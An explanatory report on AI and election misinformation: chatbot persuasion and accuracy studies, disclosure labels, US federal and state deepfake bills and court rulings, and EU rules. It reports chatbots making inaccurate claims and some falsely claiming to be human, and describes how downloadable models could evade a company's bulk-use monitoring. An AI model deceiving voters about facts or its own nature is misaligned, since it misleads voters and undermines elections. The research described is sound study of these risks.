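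Klobuchar's example of a fake polling place raised the question of how often chatbots get political facts wrong. The best evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and rated 81% accurate. They compared the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

Models were less accurate when told to pack in facts. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

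Altman had relied on users to check what ChatGPT wrote. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

None of these experiments tested chatbots' answers about where to vote. Those answers are easier to get right than policy arguments, because each polling place has one correct address and a company can get a list of addresses from election officials, as OpenAI now does. A policy argument may contain dozens of claims that can't be checked against a list like that.

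Altman's other safeguards were refusals and monitoring for bulk use. In the 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on ordinary political persuasion, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. This isn't necessarily a failure, since arguing about the minimum wage is legitimate, but a refusal policy would have to depend on who was asking and why.

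Monitoring is limited because, as Klobuchar pointed out, a company can police only its own product. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

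The second model was a customized GPT-4o, so OpenAI still had some chance of noticing. If a propagandist used downloadable models for both jobs, OpenAI would have nothing to monitor.

### Labels and warnings

A label on AI-generated content can have an effect only if people notice it. It may then make them doubt that the content is real, or make them less willing to accept its argument. The first effect can occur without the second, because a voter may know that AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing.

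In one of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues tested interaction disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to a machine. Altman and Montgomery had both supported this remedy. Some chatbots said they were AI and others claimed to be human. The two kinds were equally persuasive. Their effects differed by 0.00 on a five-point scale straight after the conversation and by 0.018 five weeks later, whereas chatbots of both kinds together had moved opinion by 0.363. The researchers cite similar results for labels on AI-written text, including those of Gallegos and colleagues. Disclosure may still be worth doing for its own sake, even though it did not protect people from persuasion.

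This result doesn't carry over directly to fake pictures. Learning who wrote an argument about tuition fees doesn't make the argument better or worse, but a photograph of an arrest matters because it seems to prove that the arrest happened, and a label takes away that proof.

The wording of a disclaimer also matters. The El-Sayed advertisement stated that it was "created in whole or in part" with AI, nearly the same phrase as in Klobuchar's bill, but did not tell viewers which parts were invented. Someone who hadn't heard of the board game might guess that it was a joke and still believe the family photograph was real.

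Altman had expected people to adapt to AI as they had adapted to Photoshop, but familiarity alone doesn't seem to have kept AI from influencing them. The American, Canadian and Polish election experiments all took place more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views. Over the following year, newer models became more persuasive than campaign advertisements and then more persuasive than professional canvassers.

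Explicit warnings have worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans in two studies talked to a chatbot that tried to change one of their attitudes or beliefs. The chatbot's effect was about 46% smaller among those who first read a warning. This supports Altman's call for "public education" more than his hope that people would learn by themselves. However, a general warning may also make people resist true arguments.

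## The laws and rulings that followed

Congress has passed no law on AI in election campaigns since the May 2023 hearing. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, found no federal rules on the subject and no consensus among the states. Senators wrote bills, and Hawley and Blumenthal took theirs almost directly from the hearing. Most of the rules now in force did not come from the hearing. California and Texas passed their first election-deepfake laws in 2019, federal regulators acted on AI robocalls because of a fake call in New Hampshire, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act two years before the hearing.

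### Bills that stalled in Congress

Klobuchar had introduced her disclaimer bill, the REAL Political Advertisements Act, the day before the hearing, but it never got a committee vote. In March 2024 she introduced a narrower version, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. The new bill required a notice only when AI had substantially generated an advertisement's images, audio or video. Cropping, colour correction and other minor edits were exempt, which largely addressed Chilson's complaint that the original bill was too broad.

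In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal turned Hawley's suggestion about Section 230 into a bill covering generative AI, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it.

The two senators also published a one-page framework for a broader law in September 2023. It combined ideas from several people at the hearing: an independent body to license advanced models, disclosure of training data, notices telling people when they are dealing with AI, and a right for individuals to sue. The Senate never voted on a bill containing all of these proposals.

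That same month Hawley joined Klobuchar, Coons, Susan Collins of Maine and Michael Bennet on the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. In *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, he said Americans should be able to vote without being "controlled or manipulated by artificial intelligence companies". The bill proposed banning people and organizations from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money, but it put no duties on AI companies as developers.

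The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) covered images, audio and video that seemed authentic, including both altered media that failed the "impression" test Chilson had criticized and fakes that would make a reasonable person believe in speech or conduct that never happened. It exempted satire and parody, as well as news organizations, provided that broadcasters flagged doubts about the material's authenticity and publications stated clearly that it was inaccurate. An AI label did not exempt an advertisement, and the ban applied all year.

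A candidate shown in a fake could ask a court to stop its distribution and claim damages, but had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill gave voters no right to sue, although Hawley had argued for one in May. It also did not cover text, so it would not have applied to the invented polling place on Elm Street or a chatbot's written arguments for a candidate.

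On 27 September 2023, two weeks after the ban was introduced, the Rules Committee heard the free-speech objections to it. On 15 May 2024 the committee approved the ban, the new disclaimer bill and a third bill to help election officials prepare for AI. "We cannot rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments," Klobuchar said, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. The committee had dropped a clause that would have made every violation of the ban automatically defamatory.

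The full Senate did not vote on any of the three. BillTrack50's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) lists the ban as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended. The same five senators reintroduced it on 31 March 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1213* (2025). LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no progress beyond the bill's referral to the Rules Committee. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

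A bill that covers more than elections has got further. It would require online platforms to remove AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the call. He said he wanted to warn the country about AI.

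The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within three weeks using an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February the commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is artificial, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The law also lets recipients sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. For this one kind of AI misinformation, voters have something close to the private right of action that Hawley wanted.

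In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the Democratic National Committee had refused to recognize it.

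The call also gave Blumenthal's subcommittee a concrete example for its hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April 2024. The witnesses included David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, and executives of companies that detect synthetic media.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed that television and radio stations ask political advertisers whether they had used AI and tell the audience if they had. The rule would not have covered online advertisements, which the commission does not regulate. It never took effect, and Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became the commission's chairman in January 2025.

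The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write a rule on AI. It announced that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban only prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. It does not cover an independent group that fabricates a scene for an attack advertisement.

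Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act in July 2026. It would prohibit the fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates or political committees in content made wholly or partly with AI. IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) reports that the bill would also write bipartisan FEC recommendations into law.

### Labels in most states, bans in three

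States have done much more than Congress. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 with election-deepfake laws in June 2026, most of them adopted in 2024 or later. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) divides them into 28 that require disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) that prohibit some deepfakes even with a label. Michigan passed its disclosure law in 2023, the same year Minnesota passed its prohibition.

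| | Michigan: disclosure | Minnesota: prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who knowingly distributes a realistic fake to hurt a candidate's chances by deceiving voters | Anyone who knowingly or recklessly spreads a realistic fake, without the depicted person's consent, to hurt a candidate or influence an election |
| When | In the 90 days before an election | At first, in the 90 days before an election; since 2024, in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting has begun |
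| Required wording | A notice that someone has manipulated the material and that it shows speech or conduct that did not occur | None, because a notice does not make the fake lawful |
| Penalty for a first offence | Up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine or both | Up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both |

In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, made the notice required by the state's deepfake law part of a fake video. The video showed him driving a tractor towards the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. It ended with an AI-generated imitation of the attorney general, Dana Nessel, telling viewers that the video "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". The law worked as intended in this case, since Nesbitt could publish the video and viewers were told that it was fake. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's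 new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) reported in July that AI advertisements had led to only one campaign finance complaint in the state.

Disclosure laws also vary in whom they protect. Louisiana's law, from June 2026, excludes candidates for federal office, so it requires no warning on a fabricated video of someone running for Congress. Leaving a required warning off an advertisement about a state or local candidate can bring two years in prison and a $2,000 fine if it damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. Louisiana also requires any campaign call that imitates a public figure's voice to disclose the imitation at the start. That notice would have defeated the purpose of the New Hampshire call, but someone willing to fake the caller ID would presumably have omitted it.

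Maryland's ban took effect on 1 June 2026. Violators face up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, much heavier penalties than Minnesota's, but a violation is also harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that someone knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with a purpose such as influencing how people vote. They must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm, and deceiving voters about a candidate is not automatically enough.

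A different part of Maryland's law most closely addresses Klobuchar's example of the fake polling place. The state's top election administrator must publicly correct false information about voting procedures, results or rights when it is credibly reported, and can ask a court to order its removal, though not from online services that only host other people's posts. The provision covers a false address whether a chatbot or a person invented it, but it would not help someone who got the address in a private chat and never reported it.

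### The deepfake laws in court

Challengers have done best against the broadest laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted one in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their *Kohls v. Bonta* page that they sued minutes later.

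One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited deceptive AI-made or altered election content in the 120 days before an election. It allowed parody only with a label, which Kohls's lawyers said was too large to fit on his videos. Judge John Mendez suspended the law two weeks after Newsom signed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) noted that the ruling did not block a separate California rule requiring candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements.

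Mendez ruled for Kohls and the other challengers in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He reasoned that AB 2839 restricted speech because of its content and so faced strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that deepfakes may endanger elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He reasoned that California could have relied on fact-checking and on people answering false speech with their own. He also found the law too vague, since the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it, and thought a compulsory label would "kill the joke".

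AB 2839 let anyone who received deceptive content sue for damages, and Mendez also objected that this included people who had suffered no injury. The lawsuits Hawley preferred might avoid this problem, since he proposed them for people who had been harmed.

The other California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down in early August 2025 because Section 230 overrode it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Section 230 therefore limits what states can require of platforms as well as what users can sue them for. The state appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026.

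Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 for similar reasons. The law banned "materially deceptive" media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people voted. Park found that it discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Minnesota's ban remains in force, but no court has yet upheld it against the free-speech argument. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in 2024. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region refused to suspend it for Franson because she had waited 16 months after it passed to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

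Elon Musk's company X brought its own case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, arguing that the ban violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicts with Section 230. The judge paused the constitutional claims during Franson's appeal but let X pursue the Section 230 claim, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she denied X's request for an early ruling in its favour. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* records that X had not shown the law could harm it in a way that gave it standing, the legal right to sue. X amended its complaint, and by September 2026 Minnesota was asking the judge to dismiss the amended version, also on standing grounds, arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

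A ruling in Montana suggests that disclosure laws are vulnerable as well. Montana requires a disclaimer on AI-generated advertisements that run within 60 days of an election and depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the political committee whose advertising he coordinates faced three complaints over AI-generated mailers. In August 2026 the state's campaign regulator conceded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

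Judge Susan Watters still thought Bartel had good reason to fear enforcement. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), she ruled on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment. Her order protects only Bartel and his committee, as Lutey (2026) explained in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Montana can therefore enforce the law against everyone else for now, though anyone it pursues is likely to cite her reasoning.

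The kind of disclosure Marcus wanted has fared better in court so far. California requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and a district court refused to suspend that law for Musk's AI company, xAI. By July 2026 xAI had appealed, and California was arguing that the law gives the public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law covers what developers disclose about their own products, so a court can uphold it without deciding what a campaign or a satirist may publish.

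### Federal attempts to override state laws

IBM asked in 2023 for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without offering federal election rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then turned to an executive order. Signed in December 2025, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The order listed subjects that the draft should leave to the states, including child safety but not elections. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana came from private lawsuits.

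### How the European Union differs

Montgomery had endorsed the EU's approach, which, like IBM's precision regulation, ties legal duties to risk. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

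These duties apply all year and to all content, including advertisements, so they are close to the general labelling Altman had favoured. They restrict satire less than California's law did. The maker of an obviously satirical deepfake must still disclose that it is a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, with duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed the start of those duties to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. A general chatbot is not intended to influence votes, so it will probably fall outside this category even if it sometimes influences them. Hirono had raised the same problem with regulating AI by its use.

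A separate EU regulation has applied to political advertising since 10 October 2025, whether or not the advertising involves AI. Each advertisement must carry a label showing its sponsor, the election it concerns, how much the sponsor paid and whether the advertisement targeted particular people. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the people concerned, and only if those people explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity. These limits address the "individual targeting" Hawley feared much more directly than any of the American laws do. Google and Meta decided that the rules were unworkable and stopped selling political advertising in the EU.
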